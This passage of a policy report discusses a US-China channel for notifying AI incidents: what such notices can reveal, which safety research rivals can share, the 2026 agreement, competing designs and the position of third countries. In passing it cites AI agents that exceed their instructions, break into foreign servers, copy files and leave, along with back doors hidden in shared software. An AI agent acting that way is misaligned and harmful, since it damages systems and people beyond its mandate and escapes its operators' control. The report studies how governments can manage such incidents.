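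Withholding the algorithms still seems right, since publishing them might have helped criminals and spies years before everyone could switch. But the American agencies could have avoided the confusion by saying on the first day, as Whitehouse did a day later, that the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's published papers. That would have revealed very little. Anyone who issues a warning without the details should at least rule out the most likely misunderstanding.

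### Companies, classification and lawyers

AI companies also have secrets to protect. The log of an agent's work can reveal the customer's business, the company's instructions to the model, and the places where the company's safeguards fail. Chinese military researchers have used the outputs of American models to train their own systems, so a company that hands a foreign government thousands of pages of logs may be giving it valuable training material.

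Military customers add more secrecy. The name of the model on a classified network may be secret, and the engineers who understand a failure may have to leave any discussion with foreigners to officials who may not understand it. Governments that share intelligence usually expect the recipient to ask before passing it on. Whitehouse followed this practice when he said that questions about who had made the encryption discovery were "for NSA". In an AI incident, an ally might know that a third country was in danger and still need Washington's permission to warn it. Governments could clear a few standard sentences for release in advance, so that nobody had to declassify anything during a crisis.

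Companies also have a legal reason to stay quiet, because a frank message to a foreign ministry could become evidence in a lawsuit. American law has partly solved this problem in other industries. It keeps the official report on an air accident out of lawsuits for damages, although victims can still sue on other evidence. A 2015 law gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared signs of cyberattacks with the government. A similar rule for AI could give companies legal protection for their warnings while leaving them liable for the accidents. If the rule also removed that liability, developers would have less reason to prevent accidents.

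States worry about liability too. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal responsibility. States could agree in advance that notifying another state of an AI incident, apologizing for it or offering to pay for repairs is not an admission of fault. Governments could then help the victim while liability was still in dispute.

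### Saying less

The simplest way to protect secrets in a notification is to leave them out. The army with the stray trucks, for example, could report only part of what it knows.

| What the army knows | What it could write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model sent the trucks, and on which network | "A software error. No commander ordered this movement." | The rival cannot test the same model |
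| The format of the forged message | "Cause to follow after repairs." | The weakness is still open |
| The trucks will stop at a certain crossroads at 02:30 | The same, in full | The rival can check this by watching |
| A tapped telephone call shows that the rival's artillery is on alert | Nothing | The source would be lost |

A message with only the first two entries would be little more convincing than an unsupported assurance. The crossroads and the time make the message persuasive, and they reveal almost nothing new because the rival would soon see the trucks anyway. Senders should look for facts like these, which the recipient can check by direct observation or on its own computers. If an agent has copied files and left, there may be no such facts.

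The sender can also commit to evidence before it is ready to show it. It could attach a fingerprint of the relevant logs to its first message and release the logs after the repair. But some logs will stay secret permanently, and their fingerprints prove nothing because the recipient can't check them against the files.

A trusted intermediary could look at such logs and tell the victim only whether they support the sender's account. The IAEA's experience suggests that states would use a body that had shown it could keep secrets. No such body exists for AI incidents, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept one that the other could infiltrate. An intermediary would also be too slow for the first hour of a crisis. It would be more useful in the following weeks, if the two governments had avoided a fight but still disagreed about what had happened.

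### Which safety research rivals can share

Rivals can also help each other avoid accidents without discussing any particular accident. Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly based in Britain and North America, examine which research on AI safety the United States and China could safely do together. They see four dangers in joint work. It might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The table summarises how they assess these dangers in four areas of research.

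| Area | Difficulty | Examples of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Lower | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security; a hidden back door lets one side fake compliance |
| Shared protocols, including standards for reporting incidents | Lower | States push for rules that favour their own companies |
| Shared computers and software tools | Higher | A partner uses them to build more capable models, or tampers with them |
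| Testing what models can do | Higher | Methods that bring out a model's best performance also help to improve it |

Protocols are safer to share than tests because they mostly record what both sides already know. A good test of a model's hacking skill shows a rival what to aim for, and may require knowledge of real networks. Even an ordinary testing trick can be valuable. Evaluators found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and some developers have built that instruction into their products. Tests for bias or false statements carry less risk.

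These are judgements, not measurements, by researchers who left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. They also correct an optimistic idea from the 2023 workshop on confidence-building measures, that safety research is largely separate from performance research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, one of the best-known safety techniques, also made models far more useful, so governments would have to assess each method separately.

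For AI incidents, the least risky things to share are a common definition, a reporting form, a format for logs and a procedure for confirming that an agent has stopped. The United States and China could work on all of these without showing each other a model. The closest counterpart to the nuclear lock would be a reliable way to stop an agent that has gone beyond its instructions. Each country would be safer if the other had one, and a simple design might reveal little about the agent. But neither army would share a design that depended on knowing exactly how a military model works, or that showed a rival how to switch that model off.

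## The United States-China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government has published little more than a sentence about it, and by early December there was no public sign that it was working. The channel will need a shared definition of an AI incident and a form for reporting one. Agreeing on these would require the two governments to reveal few secrets.

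### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting was mostly introductory and produced no concrete agreement, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A writer on the website China-US Focus thought a formal treaty was unlikely any time soon and that unilateral promises would be hard to verify. The writer also raised the idea of a hotline for AI incidents.

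That August, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, met Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue on AI* noted that China's account of the meeting pointed to a second round of AI talks. The two sides seem not to have held that round before Joe Biden left office, but they did produce the November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi Jinping on human control of nuclear decisions.

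The two governments took up AI again when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder of Reuters reported that the delegations were discussing "guardrails" and would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Anthropic's Mythos model had recently exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and the US Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to repair them. This helps explain why Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has led for the United States on a matter that diplomats or generals would normally handle. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

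Bessent expected discussion of the protocol to start within four to eight weeks, but the first AI talks that China's commerce ministry reported came four months later. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Lonergan writes that American officials at the meeting proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security.

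Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the 25th, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing the dialogue and the channel, and China's foreign ministry followed the next day.

### The two official texts

The table compares the American wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

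| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

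"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This is probably only a difference of vocabulary, but it could give an official an excuse not to report an incident. For example, the software that keeps a swarm of small drones together may be quite simple, so an official could say that its failure did not involve super intelligence.

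After its eight numbered points, the Chinese text adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Because this sentence does not mention AI and the point about AI does not mention the armed forces, it is unclear whether a military AI accident would fall under the AI channel, the memorandum, both or neither.

### What happened in November

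On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit, that Trump and Xi's next meeting would advance the AI dialogue. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The governments had still not announced a date for the exchange a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

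The leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account mentions neither the incident channel nor a round of the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place, and no public report of one seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. However, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had announced the first meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs and met by video on 13 November. The lack of a similar announcement about the AI dialogue suggests that it was delayed, but this is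 weak evidence because governments have more reason to be discreet about security than about trade.

The leaders' agreement on human control of military decisions also rests on American accounts. Bessent described it on television the day after the meeting. In one sentence, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first version would cover a drone boat changing course. Xinhua's account has only Xi's general remark about human control, which does not mention armed forces. The two governments have no shared text to consult if they dispute what they promised.

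Xi and Trump expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan could include the details of the channel.

### Four unanswered questions

Public documents don't specify who will staff the channel, what kind of incident triggers a message, what the recipient must do next, or whether the channel covers military systems. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the triggering incidents were unspecified, and they were still unspecified two months later.

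The officials most visibly involved so far are finance and trade negotiators. A treasury department doesn't normally have staff on duty around the clock to receive messages about AI incidents. The State Department has round-the-clock staff in its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, but neither government has said that the centre will have a role. If an American company's AI agent got into a Chinese power grid now, the White House might have to use the embassy or the defence telephone link to tell Beijing, as it has agreed to do.

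Bessent has given the only hint about what would trigger use of the channel. According to EconoTimes, he said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. That would cover a runaway agent at OpenAI, but not the break-ins at the South Korean banks. If someone in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to break into an American bank, Chinese officials could reasonably say that the incident was not theirs, and they might not know about it until Washington asked. Letting each government use the channel to ask questions as well as send alerts would address both problems.

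The lack of a rule about what happens after an alert may matter more. If the recipient has no duty to acknowledge a message, the sender cannot tell whether anyone has read it. An American warning about a stray AI agent could then go unread while Chinese engineers concluded that they were under attack.

### Competing designs

Specialists have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. Two of the proposals come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and share an author. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh in the newsletter Logogram, outlines a small, voluntary channel for civilian agencies to share technical facts about urgent incidents such as malfunctions, stolen models, loss of control and misuse by criminals. Officials would also use the channel for routine exchanges, so that it would still work when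 they needed it.

The State Department would run the American side of the channel, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact with AI developers. China's foreign ministry would be its counterpart, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator. Diplomats on each side would therefore have colleagues who could interpret technical evidence such as server logs. The arrangement would be lopsided, however, because Chinese network operators already have to report cybersecurity incidents within hours, whereas CAISI depends largely on agreements with companies. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but think that waiting for it to mature would take too long.

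The proposal would use civilian agencies because military contacts are usually the first to suffer when relations sour, as they did after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It would also keep attribution out of the channel and leave clearly hostile acts by states to other channels. Intelligence agencies could tolerate this arrangement more easily, since nobody would ask them to admit anything. But a victim usually doesn't know at first whether a state is behind an intrusion, so it cannot know which channel to use. It would be better to open the channel to any suspicious AI event until someone establishes who caused it.

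Their definition of an incident is also narrow. The event must endanger life or property so badly that it needs "an urgent large-scale response". The Medicare break-in would not have qualified, even if the server had been Chinese. It might still have come up in the routine exchanges, but those would be a poor way to tell Beijing that a Pentagon supplier's agent had broken into a ministry's server.

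*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren, is the larger of the two IAPS proposals. It calls for a standing body to agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee civilian and military subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

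The plan is modeled on the maritime consultations that the United States and China began in 1998. Those consultations have lasted, with interruptions, but dangerous encounters continued. The review function is the most valuable part of the plan because it would let the two sides examine why similar accidents kept happening near similar targets. But it would take much longer to set up than a simple channel, and the first serious incident may happen before it is ready.

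In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure crisis channel with China, modelled on the Washington-Moscow hotline. It would cover a major malfunction, loss of control of an autonomous system, or any other serious incident that threatened either country's security. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes it as part of a six-point framework with mandatory safety standards, independent audits and reporting of serious failures. The framework, which is not yet a bill, would largely answer the Union of Concerned Scientists' objection that a channel is pointless while companies keep the information, because companies would have to report serious failures.

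Melanie Sisson of Brookings has suggested a rule that people must keep control of cyberattacks. The rule would help a crisis channel work, because a government that requires a person to approve every attack can find out whether it ordered an intrusion by asking the people who can approve one. If its software can launch attacks without approval, the answer may be somewhere in the logs. However, outsiders could not verify compliance, and the rule would not bind criminals or software firms.

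| Design | Scope | Level | Duty | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Urgent technical incidents, not hostile acts by states | Working level, civilian | Voluntary | State Department and CAISI; foreign ministry and Cyberspace Administration |
| Godek and Elmgren | Civilian and military AI | Coordinating group with subgroups | Regular meetings and agreed procedures | Appointed representatives, technical officials, industry |
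| Cantwell | Serious incidents that threaten either country's security | Between governments | Companies report failures; duties between states not specified | Not specified |
| Military hotline | AI-enabled weapons and vehicles | Armed forces | None unless the two sides add one | Duty officers |
| Sisson | Cyberattacks | National policy | People keep control | None |

A military hotline would suit an incident such as a stray drone swarm, because the officers who lost control of it could speak directly to those in its path, but it would be a poor fit for an incident caused by a software firm's agent. Some incidents are harder to place because they begin in one sphere and appear to belong to the other, as when a commercial agent shuts down power to a naval base. If the military and civilian channels were separate, they would need a link to handle such cases. Washington's nuclear centre already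 has a link of this kind, because its director is a State Department official and the deputy has usually been an Air Force officer. Elmgren and Koh would instead give an AI centre a deputy from CAISI, but a centre that covers dual-use AI probably needs both a military deputy and one from CAISI.

### Safety, chips and suspicion

The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks. China's commerce ministry described the New York discussion as the first on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. This is an advantage because trade is the subject both leaders most want to keep discussing, and the trade negotiators have the leaders' attention.

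But trade is also what the two countries quarrel over most. Their current truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. A government that wanted to protest such a step could suspend the AI talks along with the tariff talks. A routine incident channel would be safer as a separate arrangement, like the launch notices between Washington and Moscow. For the wider dialogue, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly recommends regular exchanges between technical experts that require no concessions from either side, with export controls discussed separately.

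Separation would also help ease a Chinese worry that AI safety may become a pretext for technology barriers. Before the September summit, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for tighter regulation of frontier AI. He said this would require cooperation with China, but also that China must not become the dominant AI power. Chinese leaders and media called his warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States an advantage, while Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Both governments suspected that safety arguments were intended to slow their own companies.

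American officials have given the Chinese suspicion some support. In May, Lawder reported, Bessent said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and then "roll those out to the world". He also said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. To Beijing, sharing safety practices on those terms could look like accepting American rules while still being denied American chips.

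An incident channel is less open to this objection than most safety cooperation. Reporting that an agent has entered a hospital network, with its address and the time, does not restrict how Chinese companies build their models or what they sell. The objection would apply again if Washington used reported incidents to justify new restrictions. Bessent has already described Chinese models as "dangerous" and argued that an American lead is the best defence against them. A promise not to base trade restrictions on first reports would therefore be especially important to China.

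### How much to expect of it

Lonergan, an American scholar of cyber conflict, argues that the channel is best understood as a confidence-building measure. It does not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. It could still make some events less opaque. Bessent similarly spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

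This reading is persuasive and also explains why the agreement was possible. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and the channel adds none. But such an agreement is easy to announce and then neglect. EconoTimes quotes two doubters. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries don't share criteria for when an incident deserves notice or an understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought cooperation might start with technical information that isn't sensitive, but warned that distrust could hold it back.

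Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, an Associated Press report, quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. Wang saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make the improvement in relations outlast the two leaders' friendship. Whether it will do so will be easier to judge once the two governments have designated contact officials. Even then, the channel, like the defence telephone link, will work only if officials answer.

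Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against neglect, or against China demanding concessions in return for taking part, is that both governments feel roughly the same danger. They see signs of this in Washington's tighter oversight of frontier models after Mythos and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If Bessent is right that Beijing is talking because it is behind, the channel is more fragile, since China's interest would fall as its models improved. The incidents of the summer favour the IAPS view, because a country would object to finding a foreign agent in its servers even if it were not behind in AI.

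### What unofficial talks can add

Experts began discussing some of these questions before the governments did. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, which produced Sisson's framework and the replies by Colin Kahl and Sun Chenghao. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a public discussion that Brookings hosted in October 2026 about practical steps for the official dialogue.

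The Chinese side of this work is more specific than Beijing's official statements. One Tsinghua CISS commentary recommends that the governments begin with misuse by criminals and other non-state actors, where their interests are closest, and suggests confidence-building measures for cyber incidents involving AI. Another considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes that the two countries look for red lines both can accept. Tsinghua CISS also sees a role for scholars and retired officers, who can keep discussing crisis decisions when officials cannot.

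Unofficial experts could do much of the drafting for the channel. They could agree on a provisional list of reportable incidents, write a reporting form in both languages, and test it on cases such as the Medicare break-in without revealing secrets. Officials could then amend that draft instead of writing their own. The experts cannot make the most important decision, which is whether a Chinese duty officer may answer without first asking the leadership.

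### Two countries or many

The reasons for starting with only two states are mainly practical. The United States and China account for most of the world's progress in AI, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), and a war between them would be the worst result of a misunderstanding. Elmgren and Koh add that a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing political agendas. A government is also less likely to admit an embarrassing accident to dozens of states than to a single rival, because one of them may leak it.

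However, most known incidents have not been between the United States and China. An American agent entered Australian servers, and an attacker using a Chinese model reportedly broke into South Korean banks. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have given Australia or South Korea any information. The two powers might even discuss an agent running on servers in Brazil without telling the Brazilian government. That would give new evidence to governments that already think the great powers run AI diplomacy for their own benefit.

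Australia would still benefit, because the United States would need a way to learn quickly about incidents at American companies in order to use the channel, and it could pass that information to its allies. In the Medicare case, the Australian government could have been warned weeks before OpenAI's email. Australia would also be safer if the channel prevented a war in the Pacific that its alliance might draw it into. But neither the United States nor China would be obliged to notify Australia of an incident, so Australia would depend on American goodwill for every warning and would have no equivalent help with a Chinese AI agent.

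Cantwell's framework would partly address this by having Washington share information about serious incidents with its allies, separately from the China channel. That would help Australia but not Brazil or Indonesia, which are not American allies.

The two approaches are compatible if Washington and Beijing design the channel with other countries in mind. They could keep the messages private but publish the form and the definitions, so that any two governments could copy them. They could also promise that whichever of them reports an incident will at the same time notify any third country whose systems it has reached. That notice would only have to include what the country's engineers need to protect those systems, and it could go to the contacts in the UN's cyber directory. Notification of missile launches already works on two levels, with a strict agreement between Washington and Moscow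 and the looser Hague Code of Conduct for a much larger group of countries.
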